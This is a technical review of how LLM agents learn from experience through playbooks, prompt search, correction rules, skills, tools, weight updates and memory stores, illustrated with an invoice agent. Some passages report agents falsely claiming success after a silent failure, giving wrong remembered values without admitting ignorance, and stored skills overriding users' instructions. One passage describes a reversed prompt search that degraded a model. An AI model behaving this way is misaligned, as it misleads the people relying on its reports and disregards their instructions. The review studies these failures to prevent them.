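$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid j \text{ included}] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid j \text{ omitted}]$$

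where $y$ is the score on a task. The variance of the estimate is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of practice tasks and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the score. If tasks count as passed or failed and the agent passes about half, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 400 practice runs give a standard error of 5 points. A single lesson that adds one point would therefore be invisible, which is why the method tests lessons in blocks.

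The method keeps the blocks with a positive estimated effect. It then tests the shortened playbooks, the complete ones and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and uses whichever does best. Across ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, average success was 66.9 percent with this method, 55.5 percent with the complete playbook, 54.1 percent with no playbook and 53.8 percent when the agent chose which lessons to keep. The complete playbooks therefore improved on having no playbook by only 1.4 percentage points on average. To use the method, a company needs several hundred practice runs and a reliable grader. The invoice company could get both by replaying stored invoices that the clerk has checked.

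Nguyen and colleagues compared a version of ACE that only adds entries to its playbook with their own method, REPAIR, which also revises, merges and deletes them. With REPAIR, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 80.5 percent on financial calculations and from 53.6 to 59.7 percent on FiNER. Deletion alone may not explain the gains, because REPAIR also gives the reflector earlier failures confirmed against reference answers. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that improves the procedure for building the context as well as the context itself, and reports training 13.6 times as fast as ACE.

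### Searching for a better prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of searching for better prompts, called Genetic-Pareto. The method writes many versions of a prompt and uses test results to choose which to keep. It needs a scoring program and a set of tasks, divided into tasks for feedback and tasks for selection.

1. **Select a candidate.** GEPA looks up which prompt did best on each selection task. It discards prompts that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, and picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on many tasks.
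2. **Run it.** The system attempts a small batch of feedback tasks with this prompt. GEPA records the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error or an expert's explanation of a grade.
3. **Reflect and mutate.** A language model reads these records, works out which instructions led to success or failure, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. **Test the new version.** If it scores better than its parent on the same batch, GEPA runs it on all the selection tasks and adds it to the candidates.

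When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection tasks.

The selection rule preserves useful ideas in prompts with mediocre average scores. Suppose one prompt for the invoice agent gets 90 percent of invoices right but fails on credit notes, while another gets 80 percent right and handles credit notes well. A search that always continued from the prompt with the best average would discard the second prompt. Across four tasks, GEPA's rule improved the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 points for always continuing from the best prompt.

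Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Singh and colleagues used to train on changed environments. With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average over six benchmarks from 45.23 to 54.85, while GRPO raised it to 48.91. GEPA averaged about 3,900 attempts per benchmark, and GRPO used 24,000. It helps to explain the difference that GEPA learns from written accounts of failures, which contain more information than the scores GRPO learns from.

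Reinforcement learning still beat GEPA on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, by 38 percent to 32 percent, though the difference is only about two of the 30 problems. Even so, instructions are plausibly less useful when a model lacks a skill than when it lacks information about the task. Most of the six benchmarks also involve answering questions in a few steps, so they provide little evidence about agents that make dozens of tool calls.

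In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, GEPA raised the AppWorld average with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 46.4 percent, while ACE raised it to 59.4 percent. On FiNER with Llama-3.3-70B, GEPA lowered accuracy from 62.5 to 59.4 percent. However, GEPA did better than ACE on the harder questions of a database benchmark. These comparisons come from ACE's developers and need independent repetition.

GEPA tends to produce compact instructions, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed playbooks and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. Pham and colleagues' results are evidence against using long instructions by default, and Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks need only short ones. A company with many detailed exceptions, like the one with the invoices, has more reason to use a long playbook, provided it measures the effect.

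Harmless-looking text can cause a failure that nobody would predict from reading the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for prompts that lower performance, and it added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions for AIME problems. GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model began to print the placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer. Ordinary edits will rarely be this damaging, because this search was set up to find such failures.

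### Correction rules that an expert approves

A deployer can also correct an agent's output without changing the agent. In *Agent Gym*, Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) place a layer of rules between an agent and the final result. They designed the framework for agents in any field, and their example implementation processes invoices. Each rule has conditions, which ordinary software checks, and an action. The action can set a field to a fixed value, have a language model correct certain fields, or have the model continue work that the agent stopped too early. The framework keeps the agent's original output alongside the corrected version.

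The most useful part of the design is how it turns the expert's complaint into a rule. The expert describes the problem in ordinary language, and a model drafts the rule's conditions and action. A program then runs three checks on the draft.

1. The rule must have a valid form.
2. Its conditions must match the case that the expert complained about. If they do not, the model broadens them.
3. The program applies the conditions to a sample of other cases. If the rule matches cases it should not, the model narrows it, for example by adding the supplier's name or a range of amounts.

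The program repeats this up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the expert sees a warning along with the rule. No rule takes effect without the expert's approval.

For the date error, the draft rule might match every ambiguous date. Checking it against other cases would reveal the American suppliers, and the model would narrow the rule before it caused errors. But a rule can also match another invoice because that invoice contains the same error. If the model excludes that invoice by limiting the rule to "supplier X", the rule becomes too narrow. To avoid that, the company should run the check on invoices whose correct entries it knows and count how many the rule fixes and how many it makes wrong.

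The checks cover a sample of cases and mostly test when a rule applies, so they don't guarantee that the rule is correct, as Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues claim they do. If the rule's action calls a language model, the correction itself can still be wrong. Agent Gym is a well-specified process, but the paper reports no accuracy results, so its benefit is unproven.

Correction rules outside the agent can hide a growing problem. If one rule fires on every other invoice, the agent is doing that part of its job badly. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues recommend moving such a correction into the agent and removing the rule, although their software does not yet do this automatically.

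### Rules distilled from failures

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the expert from the process. When the agent fails, a separate model reads the trajectory and writes a short instruction, which the paper calls a skill. The harness adds the most relevant skills to the prompt of each later task, so a new skill can take effect immediately.

The tests used simulated workdays in which an agent edits files and answers questions about procedures. In the longer, 30-day simulation, the instructions raised accuracy from 41.1 to 44.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 21.4 to 28.3 percent for Kimi-K2.5. Most instructions were about writing times in a standard format, backing up files before changing them and following naming conventions. One instruction about backups, which the system wrote on day 2, let the agent complete a task on day 19 that it failed without the instruction.

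Knowing the rule was often not enough to complete a task. In the longer simulation, Kimi-K2.5 completed only 2.0 percent of the file tasks, with or without the instructions. In the shorter simulation, where the file tasks depended mostly on following conventions, completion rose from 18.2 to 33.8 percent with the instructions. The researchers wrote both simulations themselves and reused the same few conventions throughout, which favours this kind of learning.

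MetaClaw adds instructions to its library but never removes them, so if the company drops its backup policy, the old instruction remains. No expert has checked whether that instruction was right when it was added.

### Tools that replace repeated reasoning

When an agent repeats a step hundreds of times, it can be better to stop it from reasoning about that step. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Amazon for an agent that diagnoses warehouse alarms. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a robot's error rate exceeds a limit. It used to write new code to query the data at each point, but now language models write a tool for each decision in advance.

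1. An agent works through the decision on three example cases. Its trajectory reveals details missing from the written procedure, such as field names and how the data represents missing values.
2. A tool-making model writes a program from the procedure and these trajectories.
3. The program runs on 100 to 200 cases with known answers.
4. If it gets any wrong, another call to the model diagnoses the failures and the tool-maker revises the program, for up to three rounds. The version that passes the most cases goes into use.

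The example trajectories and the repair rounds were both necessary. With GLM-4.7 as the tool-maker, 75.7 percent of tools written from the procedure alone were right on every case in a separate test set, compared with 94.5 percent when both were added. Four decision points caused almost all the remaining failures, either because the example cases omitted something or because the procedure was ambiguous. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, adding cases and clarifying the text raised the share to 99.9 percent. So some errors that seem to be the agent's come from the instructions people wrote.

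On 1,500 past alarms, the tools lowered the agent's error rate from 2.8 to 1.8 percent with one model and from 1.7 to 0.8 percent with another. In production, the median time per alarm fell by 42 percent. Generating the whole set of tools took about 800,000 tokens, which only had to be spent once and is little compared with what a busy agent uses. That figure excludes the work of labelling the cases. Experts had to specify how to determine the right answers, and many companies would find this the hardest part.

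If a tool reports an error, the agent goes back to writing its own code for that step. But if a change causes no error, the tool can keep returning wrong answers. Its errors will be consistent, which Kujanpää and colleagues found makes changes in the data easier to spot in the logs. Each tool has a version number, and staff can switch back to an earlier version without retraining the agent.

The invoice company could have a tool that takes the supplier and the printed date and returns either a standard date or the word "ambiguous". The agent would still have to read the date from the page, but it would no longer guess the format.

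### When stored lessons and skills cause failures

A correct skill can still hurt an agent that uses it badly. Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 series of related work. KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 44.0 to 65.7 percent. The success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 37.3 to 28.9 percent, a loss of about 14 tasks. Haiku may have been unable to apply the extra text, or it may have written poor skills. Giving Haiku the skills Opus stored would help separate these explanations. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

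Fan and colleagues also cite research in which automatically generated skills contained bugs or overrode the user's instructions, and other work on skills whose brittle assumptions made them unsuitable for later tasks. For example, an invoice skill that ends with "mark the entry as ready for payment" would override the manager's instructions if the manager had asked the agent to hold that supplier's payments. KEEL reduces this risk by treating skills as advice that cannot override the task. It also tracks each claim within a skill separately, confirming it when later use supports it and hiding it when direct evidence contradicts it. These precautions raised the estimated cost per task with Opus 4.6 from $0.19 to $0.80.

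Moving lessons to a different model or kind of work adds another risk, though it can work well. Prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) found mixed results in simulated customer service. A playbook from airline tasks lowered Qwen3-32B's success on retail tasks from 72.4 to 60.8 percent. Generic advice with the same structure lowered it only to 70.7 percent, which suggests that the harm came from the playbook's content rather than the extra text. Other transfers added 8 to 10 points. Only one effect remained statistically significant after correction for the 135 combinations studied, so the individual figures are best treated as warnings. A deployer who switches models should retest the old playbook.

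Evidence too weak to show that a change is harmful can still be enough to reject it. In *ETA* (2026), a study of agents for embodied tasks, successes fell from 4 to 1 in 30 held-out runs when the agent used a playbook it had written itself. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the playbook still failed its acceptance test, which required a gain without regression. Requiring evidence that a change helps is sensible when the alternative is an agent that already works.

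### Changing the weights

MetaClaw also trains the model with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the existing ones. Training starts only when the user is away, because loading the new weights briefly interrupts the service.

Combining this with written instructions creates a timing problem. Suppose the agent misreads a date on Monday and the system writes an instruction that prevents the error from Tuesday on. If Monday's failure then goes into the training data, training penalises the model for a mistake that the instruction has already fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels every trajectory with the version of the instruction library in use at the time. It uses failures to write new instructions, and when the library changes, it deletes all older trajectories from the training data. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* contrasts this with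 OpenClaw-RL, a related framework that feeds signals from each interaction directly into training.

The version stamp records changes in the agent's instructions but not in its environment. If the meaning of a tax code changes without notice, trajectories from before the change keep a valid stamp and stay in the training data until the next instruction arrives.

Adding training raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the longer simulation from 28.3 percent with instructions alone to 40.6 percent, and the share of file tasks it completed from 2.0 to 16.5 percent. Its results on multiple-choice questions became slightly worse, an example of new weights affecting work that nobody meant to change. The researchers trained only this model and did not compare training with version stamps to ordinary training, so the benefit of separating the data is untested.

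### Choosing where to put a correction

Adding a sentence to the prompt is a good temporary fix for the date error. A tested date tool is probably the best permanent one, because the same narrow decision comes up every day and has a checkable answer. Training would be hard to justify for a convention that fits in one sentence. The table compares how the options typically work, though the details depend on the harness.

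| Form of change | Speed | Scope | Cost | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Next task | Every task that uses the prompt | Little to write; extra tokens on every call | Easy: restore the old text |
| Correction rule | As soon as an expert approves it | Cases that match its conditions | Expert time; almost no computing if the action is fixed | Easy: switch the rule off |
| Skill | Next task for which the harness retrieves it | Related tasks, including some it does not suit | Model calls to write it; extra tokens on each use | Fairly easy: remove it, if the harness records where it was used |
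| Tool | After writing and testing | One step, wherever the agent calls the tool | Labelled cases and testing at first; cheap to run | Easy with version numbers: return to the previous one |
| Weights | Hours to days, once there is enough data | Potentially every task | Training data, computing and a full round of tests | Old weights can be reloaded, but one lesson cannot be removed by itself |

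## Storing experience in memory

A lesson in the prompt reaches every task that uses the prompt. When an agent has hundreds of lessons, the harness usually keeps them in a memory store and shows the agent only the few that seem relevant to the current task. Each operation on the store can lose or distort a correct lesson. The hypothetical invoice agent's work could therefore get worse over a year even if the software, tax rules and suppliers' habits stayed the same and no record became stale.

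| Operation | Main choices |
|---|---|
| Writing | Whole trajectories or short lessons; successes only or failures too |
| Retrieving | How many records to show the agent, and how often during a task |
| Merging | Whether a model combines records, and when |
| Deleting | What counts as evidence that a record is useless or harmful |

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) describes each record as a key and a value. The harness compares the key with the new task to decide whether the record is relevant, and the agent reads the value. Adding new records doesn't erase old ones, but old and new records compete for the limited space in the agent's context.

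### Whole trajectories or short lessons

Hu and colleagues tested both forms with the model Qwen-Plus in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The agent practised on 200 simple tasks, such as putting a bowl on the fridge, and then on 200 tasks in which it had to clean the object first. The harness stored either the whole trajectory of each task or about three lessons that a model extracted from it. The table gives the percentage of 100 new cleaning tasks that the agent solved. Without memory, it solved 54 percent.

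| What the harness stored | Practice on cleaning tasks only | Practice on simple tasks first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| Lessons | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |

A trajectory is the better record when the next task is of the same kind, because the agent can copy its steps, but those steps can mislead the agent when the task differs. The simple trajectories, for example, go from picking up the object to putting it down without cleaning it. Adding them did most of its harm on hard tasks, lowering success by 26.1 points among the 46 that the agent failed without memory.

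The last column overstates the advantage of lessons. After both rounds of practice, the two success rates were practically equal, and the rate with lessons rose more partly because it started lower. The advantage was clearer in BabyAI, a grid world, where the agent's final success rate was 55.0 percent with lessons and 46.0 percent with trajectories. Hu and colleagues used only one pair of task types in each environment and ran each test twice. When the harder tasks came first, it made little difference whether the agent stored lessons or trajectories.

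*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in coding agents. An agent that retrieved a trajectory from another kind of task copied its exact commands and caused errors, whereas an agent that retrieved a general lesson could adapt. Last month's trajectory is probably the best guide for a supplier who sends the same invoice every month, but for a new supplier the agent needs a lesson on how to work out the date format.

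The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out that lessons omit the evidence that justified them. A shortcut that worked once can end up in memory as a general skill. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that links each lesson to its source, so that the agent can check whether the lesson fits the task.

### Lessons from failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a memory that stores lessons from failures as well as successes. After each task, a language model judges from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded, without a correct answer to compare against. Successful trajectories yield strategies to reuse, and failed ones yield mistakes to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The harness adds new lessons without rewriting old ones, and retrieves lessons from the earlier tasks most similar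 to the current one.

On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 46.7 to 53.9 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 42.1 percent with a memory that stored whole successful trajectories and 44.1 percent with one that stored successful workflows. ReasoningBank also increased the share of real software faults that the Gemini models repaired, by 4.6 percentage points for Flash and 3.4 for Pro.

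Ouyang and colleagues measured the value of failures by running the shopping tasks with and without failed trajectories in memory. ReasoningBank solved 46.5 percent of the tasks using successes alone and 49.7 percent using both. The difference is only about six tasks, so the experiment needs repeating. Adding failures to the workflow memory lowered its score from 44.4 to 42.2 percent, much as stored failures hurt ExpRAG in Evo-Memory. Failed trajectories seem to be useful only after they have been turned into warnings.

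The model can draw better lessons from several attempts at the same task than from one, because it can compare what the successful and failed attempts did. When Gemini 2.5 Flash made five attempts per task, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded on 51.8 percent of WebArena tasks, 3 percentage points more than with single attempts. However, the agent does about five times the work on every task.

### How a stored error spreads

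Agents tend to copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* and called it experience-following. They found that the more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the output in that record.

Memory helps because the agent can reuse saved examples, but this also lets errors spread. Suppose the invoice agent books a hotel bill to the wrong cost account on Monday and saves the entry as an example. When a similar bill arrives on Tuesday, the harness retrieves Monday's example, and the agent copies the wrong account and saves that entry too. By Friday, the store may hold five examples with the same wrong account. If the clerk corrects the entries only in the accounting software, all five examples remain in memory.

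Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records to an agent's memory, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent answered questions about health records, another predicted a car's path, and the third classified attacks on a network. Each agent's memory started with 100 or 180 records. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
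|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. Adding only what a language model approved helped greatly with health records but hurt the driving agent. The last rule simulates a careful human reviewer, so its results show how well memory can work when nearly every verdict is right. The invoice company comes close to that accuracy if the harness waits for the clerk's check before saving an example.

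To confirm that errors were spreading through memory, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with correct paths in place of the agent's own stored outputs. When the agent stored all its outputs, or all those the language model approved, it fell further and further behind the agent using correct paths. It caught up under the strictest rule for what to store.

ReasoningBank appears to be less affected by unreliable verdicts. Its judging model was right 72.7 percent of the time on the shopping tasks, and success rates were similar across simulated accuracies between 70 and 90 percent. This may be because a lesson from a misjudged trajectory can still be sensible advice, whereas an agent can copy a wrong output directly. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this explanation remains untested.

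### How much to retrieve, and how often

Retrieving more records makes the agent more likely to see the right one, but also more likely to confuse it with similar ones. The agents in Xiong and colleagues' study received one, three or four records per task. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, five relevant records worked about as well as the full history. Neither result gives a number that suits every agent.

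Hu and colleagues varied how lessons were stored and searched, while keeping each retrieval to about three lessons. The harness stored the lessons from one task as a bundle, stored each lesson separately, or stored them separately and searched again every four steps. In BabyAI, the agent first learned a mixture of tasks, then tasks that all required finding an object. The table gives its success rates on the object-finding tasks, where it scored 49% without memory.

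| Arrangement | Practice on finding objects only | Practice on mixed tasks first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundles | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |
| Separate lessons | 32.0 | 47.0 | +15.0 |
| Separate lessons, repeated search | 48.0 | 45.5 | −2.5 |

The agent gained most from the earlier practice when its lessons were stored separately, but it still scored lower than with bundles and slightly lower than with no memory. Separate lessons also caused the most forgetting. After the agent practised finding objects, its success on the mixed tasks fell by 10 points. The store still held the old lessons, but it had filled with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, and the harness retrieved that advice instead. In the same way, two hundred notes telling the invoice agent to check the order number could keep the harness from retrieving its one note on year-end closing.

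Repeated searching worked best on household tasks of a single kind, where it raised success from 55.0 to 79.5 percent. Those tasks have distinct stages, so the agent needs different advice as it proceeds. *REM* (2026), which describes a memory for coding agents, similarly argues that a record's value depends on the agent's state when the agent receives it.

### What repeated merging does

A growing store invites consolidation, in which a language model combines many records into a few general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when the model keeps doing this. They gave it the same trajectories in three ways:

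- **One-shot:** the model reads all the trajectories and writes the lessons in a single pass.
- **Grouped:** the model does this separately for each kind of task, and the harness joins the results.
- **Streaming:** the model reads the trajectories in small batches and revises its earlier lessons after each batch.

In household tasks, consolidating experience separately for each kind of task worked better than mixing all the kinds, and updating the memory batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points below consolidating the whole pool at once. Each batch update includes the model's earlier lessons in its input, so a mistake in the first batch can affect every later version of the memory. In science tasks, the score rose until about the 20th update and then declined, sometimes to below the score without memory. A shopping agent succeeded on 64 percent of its tasks with a memory built from 8 examples,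 but on 20 percent with 128 examples, the same as with no memory.

The clearest test uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a series of these puzzles from known families with known solutions, so faulty source material cannot explain faulty lessons in memory. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it consolidate their correct solutions. With one-shot consolidation, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds. With streaming consolidation, it solved 52.6 percent after ten rounds. The paper's abstract says GPT-5.4 failed 54 percent of the puzzles, but the results show that it solved roughly that share.

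Testing a model on puzzles it has just solved exaggerates any later decline, because some of those successes were luck. A larger test reduces this problem. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5 percent per run without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 percent after ten. The standard deviation between runs was about 5 points, so the drop after one round could be chance, but the drop after ten is too large to be.

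To find out which part of the update causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues ran the same stream with different restrictions.

| What each update may do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
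| Keep the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but in these figures forbidding it adds only 6.8 points, while hiding the earlier lessons adds another 20. Both results suggest that a model should write each lesson from the original evidence, not from its own previous summary.

Stronger models declined too. In another test, coding agents could inspect, revise and delete anything in their memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 with memory and ended at 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 48. Comparing the end with the peak overstates the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. But even compared with their scores without memory, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ended 10 points lower. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended higher.

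The problem lay in the lessons. Some combined puzzles from different families, some had lost the conditions under which they applied, and some fitted only the examples the model had seen. In the shopping test, one workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow improved the results.

### Why lessons can both help and harm

Hu and colleagues found that lessons transfer better than trajectories, while Zhang and colleagues found that raw trajectories often worked better than lessons. Both findings can be true because the studies differ in how the harness maintained the lessons and how the agent used them.

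In Hu and colleagues' study, a model wrote the lessons after each task and never revised them. The steep losses in Zhang and colleagues' study came from repeated updating. When Zhang and colleagues only added lessons and hid the earlier ones, which is close to Hu and colleagues' method, accuracy came within 7 points of the accuracy with raw trajectories.

Many of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons also tested agents on the kinds of task they had learned from. On such tasks, Hu and colleagues also found that trajectories worked better than lessons, by 80.5 to 65.5 percent. Lessons showed a benefit when the task changed. Both studies included the tasks of placing an object and placing a clean one. Lessons written once from the first task helped with the second, but Zhang and colleagues found that lessons interfered more the more often a model had distilled them.

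Their comparison between trajectories and published memory methods also somewhat favors trajectories. They counted a method as beaten if any of several ways of showing the trajectories scored higher, which gave trajectories several chances to score higher through noise. ACE, the method that edits a playbook entry by entry, scored 74 percent on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, higher than any version with trajectories.

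A reasonable design for the invoice agent would keep every trajectory, write lessons separately and link each lesson to its source. If the list of lessons became too long, a model could write a new one in one pass, perhaps monthly, from the original trajectories grouped by kind of invoice. The company would test the new list on stored invoices before using it. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also groups trajectories by workflow before extracting skills, and reports less forgetting and better transfer. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) includes an operation that splits one record into several, which could repair a bad merge if the details are still stored somewhere.

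### Deciding what to delete

Deleting records limits both crowding in memory and the spread of errors. Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules. One removes records the agent has rarely retrieved recently. The other removes records that have been used repeatedly if the tasks that used them went badly on average.

When the verdicts on each task were correct, the first rule shrank the health-record agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. But like deletion by age, it would remove the invoice agent's year-end notes.

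When the verdicts were right, the second rule raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on health records and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. When a language model supplied the verdicts, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, probably because it removed good records. Xiong and colleagues also combined the rules, which left only 248 health records and gave an accuracy of 42.9 percent. Their formula deletes a record only if it meets both conditions, but the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone. The software must therefore delete records that meet either condition, so following the formula would not reproduce their method.

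The second rule also catches records that are correct but misleading. Some tasks look alike but need different answers, such as two hotel bills when only one is for a customer event. An example from one task is then a bad guide to the other.

### Reliability over a long deployment

These losses build up gradually, so a test in an agent's first week will miss most of them. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured them in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* with AgingBench, a benchmark that simulates 50 sessions with an assistant. The conversations include facts about budgets, projects or appointments, which the assistant has to recall at ten points between session 8 and session 50. A program compares each answer with the known value. The benchmark tests memory for facts, which is simpler than applying a lesson.

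Zhu and colleagues distinguish four causes of decline. Compression loses details when the system writes or rewrites its memory. Interference occurs when the right fact is still in memory but similar facts crowd it out. Revision errors follow a change in the facts, and maintenance errors follow an operation on the agent, such as replacing its model. If neither the environment nor the agent changes, only compression and interference can cause decline. The table shows both for five of the ten memory systems, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with the newer GPT-6-luna.

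| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG: keeps all conversations and searches them | 0% → 0% | 37 → 37 points |
| SimpleMem: extracts items and searches them | 8% → 0% | 29 → 11 points |
| Self-managed: the model keeps its own notes | 76% → 9% | 17 → 3 points |
| Summarize: the model maintains a summary | 88% → 56% | 15 → 21 points |
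| Consolidating: the model rewrites its memory to fit a limit | 88% → 97% | 16 → 17 points |

A newer model helps only with the work it does itself. It made the self-managed notes far more complete but could not improve the search in naive RAG, which often failed to return the right passage. In the last row, the drop in accuracy at session 50 is uncertain because each figure covers about 144 facts, and with 97 percent of them missing, the accuracy is based on about four.

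Keeping everything avoids compression but doesn't prevent interference, which is hard for users to notice. An agent using naive RAG rarely said that it didn't know, and it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The prompt discouraged it from admitting ignorance, so real agents may do so more often. On the other hand, the questions specified exactly which fact was needed. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with requests that depended on a remembered fact without asking for it, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems they tested.

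Replacing the model can damage memory even when nothing else changes. In one test, a new model replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 at session 30 in a system with consolidating memory. By session 50, the share of early facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than when Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed in place. Similar replacements hardly affected systems that store items and search them.

### Locating a memory failure

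A wrong answer does not show which operation failed. AgingBench separates the possibilities by running the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its memory normally, with accuracy $A_1$. In the second, a perfect search delivers the relevant records from the agent's own store, giving $A_2$. In the third, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original history, giving $A_3$. Then

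$$\text{write error} = A_3 - A_2, \quad \text{read error} = A_2 - A_1, \quad \text{use error} = 1 - A_3$$

Suppose the invoice agent gets 70 percent of a set of stored invoices right with its normal memory, 78 percent with perfect search and 94 percent with the original evidence. Of the 30 points it loses, 16 come from errors in writing to memory, 8 from errors in retrieval and 6 from failing to use the information it has. Improving the search would recover at most 8 points. The perfect search must also return similar records that could mislead the agent, or the test will understate how often the agent fails to use its information correctly.

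Write error covers both lessons that the harness never stored and lessons that it stored wrongly. To separate these, and to explain a single failure, someone has to inspect the case:

1. **Find the evidence.** Identify the earlier trajectory or correction that should have prevented the failure, and write down the lesson it supports. If there is none, memory is not at fault.
2. **Search the whole store for that lesson.** If it is missing, check older versions of the store. The harness may never have written it, or a later merge or deletion may have removed it.
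3. **Compare the stored lesson with the evidence.** It may be false, too broad or missing a condition. Correct it and run the task again with the corrected version in the context.
4. **Read the prompt from the failed task.** If the lesson is right but absent from the prompt, the harness did not retrieve it. Insert it by hand and run the task again. If the agent now succeeds, improve the key or the search, or remove near-duplicates.
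5. **If the lesson was in the prompt, find out why the agent ignored it.** Remove competing records first, then try a clearer wording. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes agents that retrieve a written workflow and still leave out intermediate steps. For a step that the agent keeps omitting, a check in the workflow may work better than another note.

Each task needs several reruns with and without the change, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by chance. The procedure also requires data that many harnesses don't keep: the full prompt of each task, the identifiers of the retrieved records and the earlier versions of the store.

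## Keeping stored experience correct after a change

In a stable environment, memory fails because the harness or the agent mishandles a record, but a change in the environment can make even a correctly handled record wrong. Stale experience is retained experience that was correct when the agent stored it and is now wrong. If the accounting vendor swaps the meanings of tax codes 2 and 3, the hypothetical invoice agent's note on tax codes becomes stale, and so does every saved example that contains either code.

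### The renamed calendar field

Xu and colleagues built their Experience Rot study around cases like this one. An agent creates a calendar event and correctly lists the people invited in a field called `attendees`. Before it creates a second event, the field is renamed `guests`. The current tool definition shows the new name, but the agent still sends `attendees`. The service ignores the outdated field and saves the event with nobody invited, yet the agent reports success. When the same model has not done the first task, it uses `guests` and creates the event correctly.

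The study uses a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. Three of the changes are visible in the tool definition: the renamed field, an end time replaced by a duration, and priority labels such as "urgent" replaced by codes such as "p0". The other four change only what a number means. Depending on the version, the highest priority is 1 or 4, weekday 0 is Monday or Sunday, January is month 1 or 0, and a duration is in minutes or seconds. All seven changes are silent, because the service acknowledges an outdated request the same way as a correct one.

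The agent first completes a task itself, and the attempt counts only if the stored result is right. It then does a similar final task on the same version (valid experience) or on the other version (stale experience). In a third condition, it does only the final task. Xu and colleagues ran every change in both directions with six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The table shows the percentage of final tasks the agents got right.

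| Where the agent could find the current usage | No experience | Valid experience | Stale experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition lists the new field or value | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Only the documentation lists the new field or value | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Only the documentation explains the number | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| Documentation gives the number's range but not its meaning | 63 | 100 | 23 |

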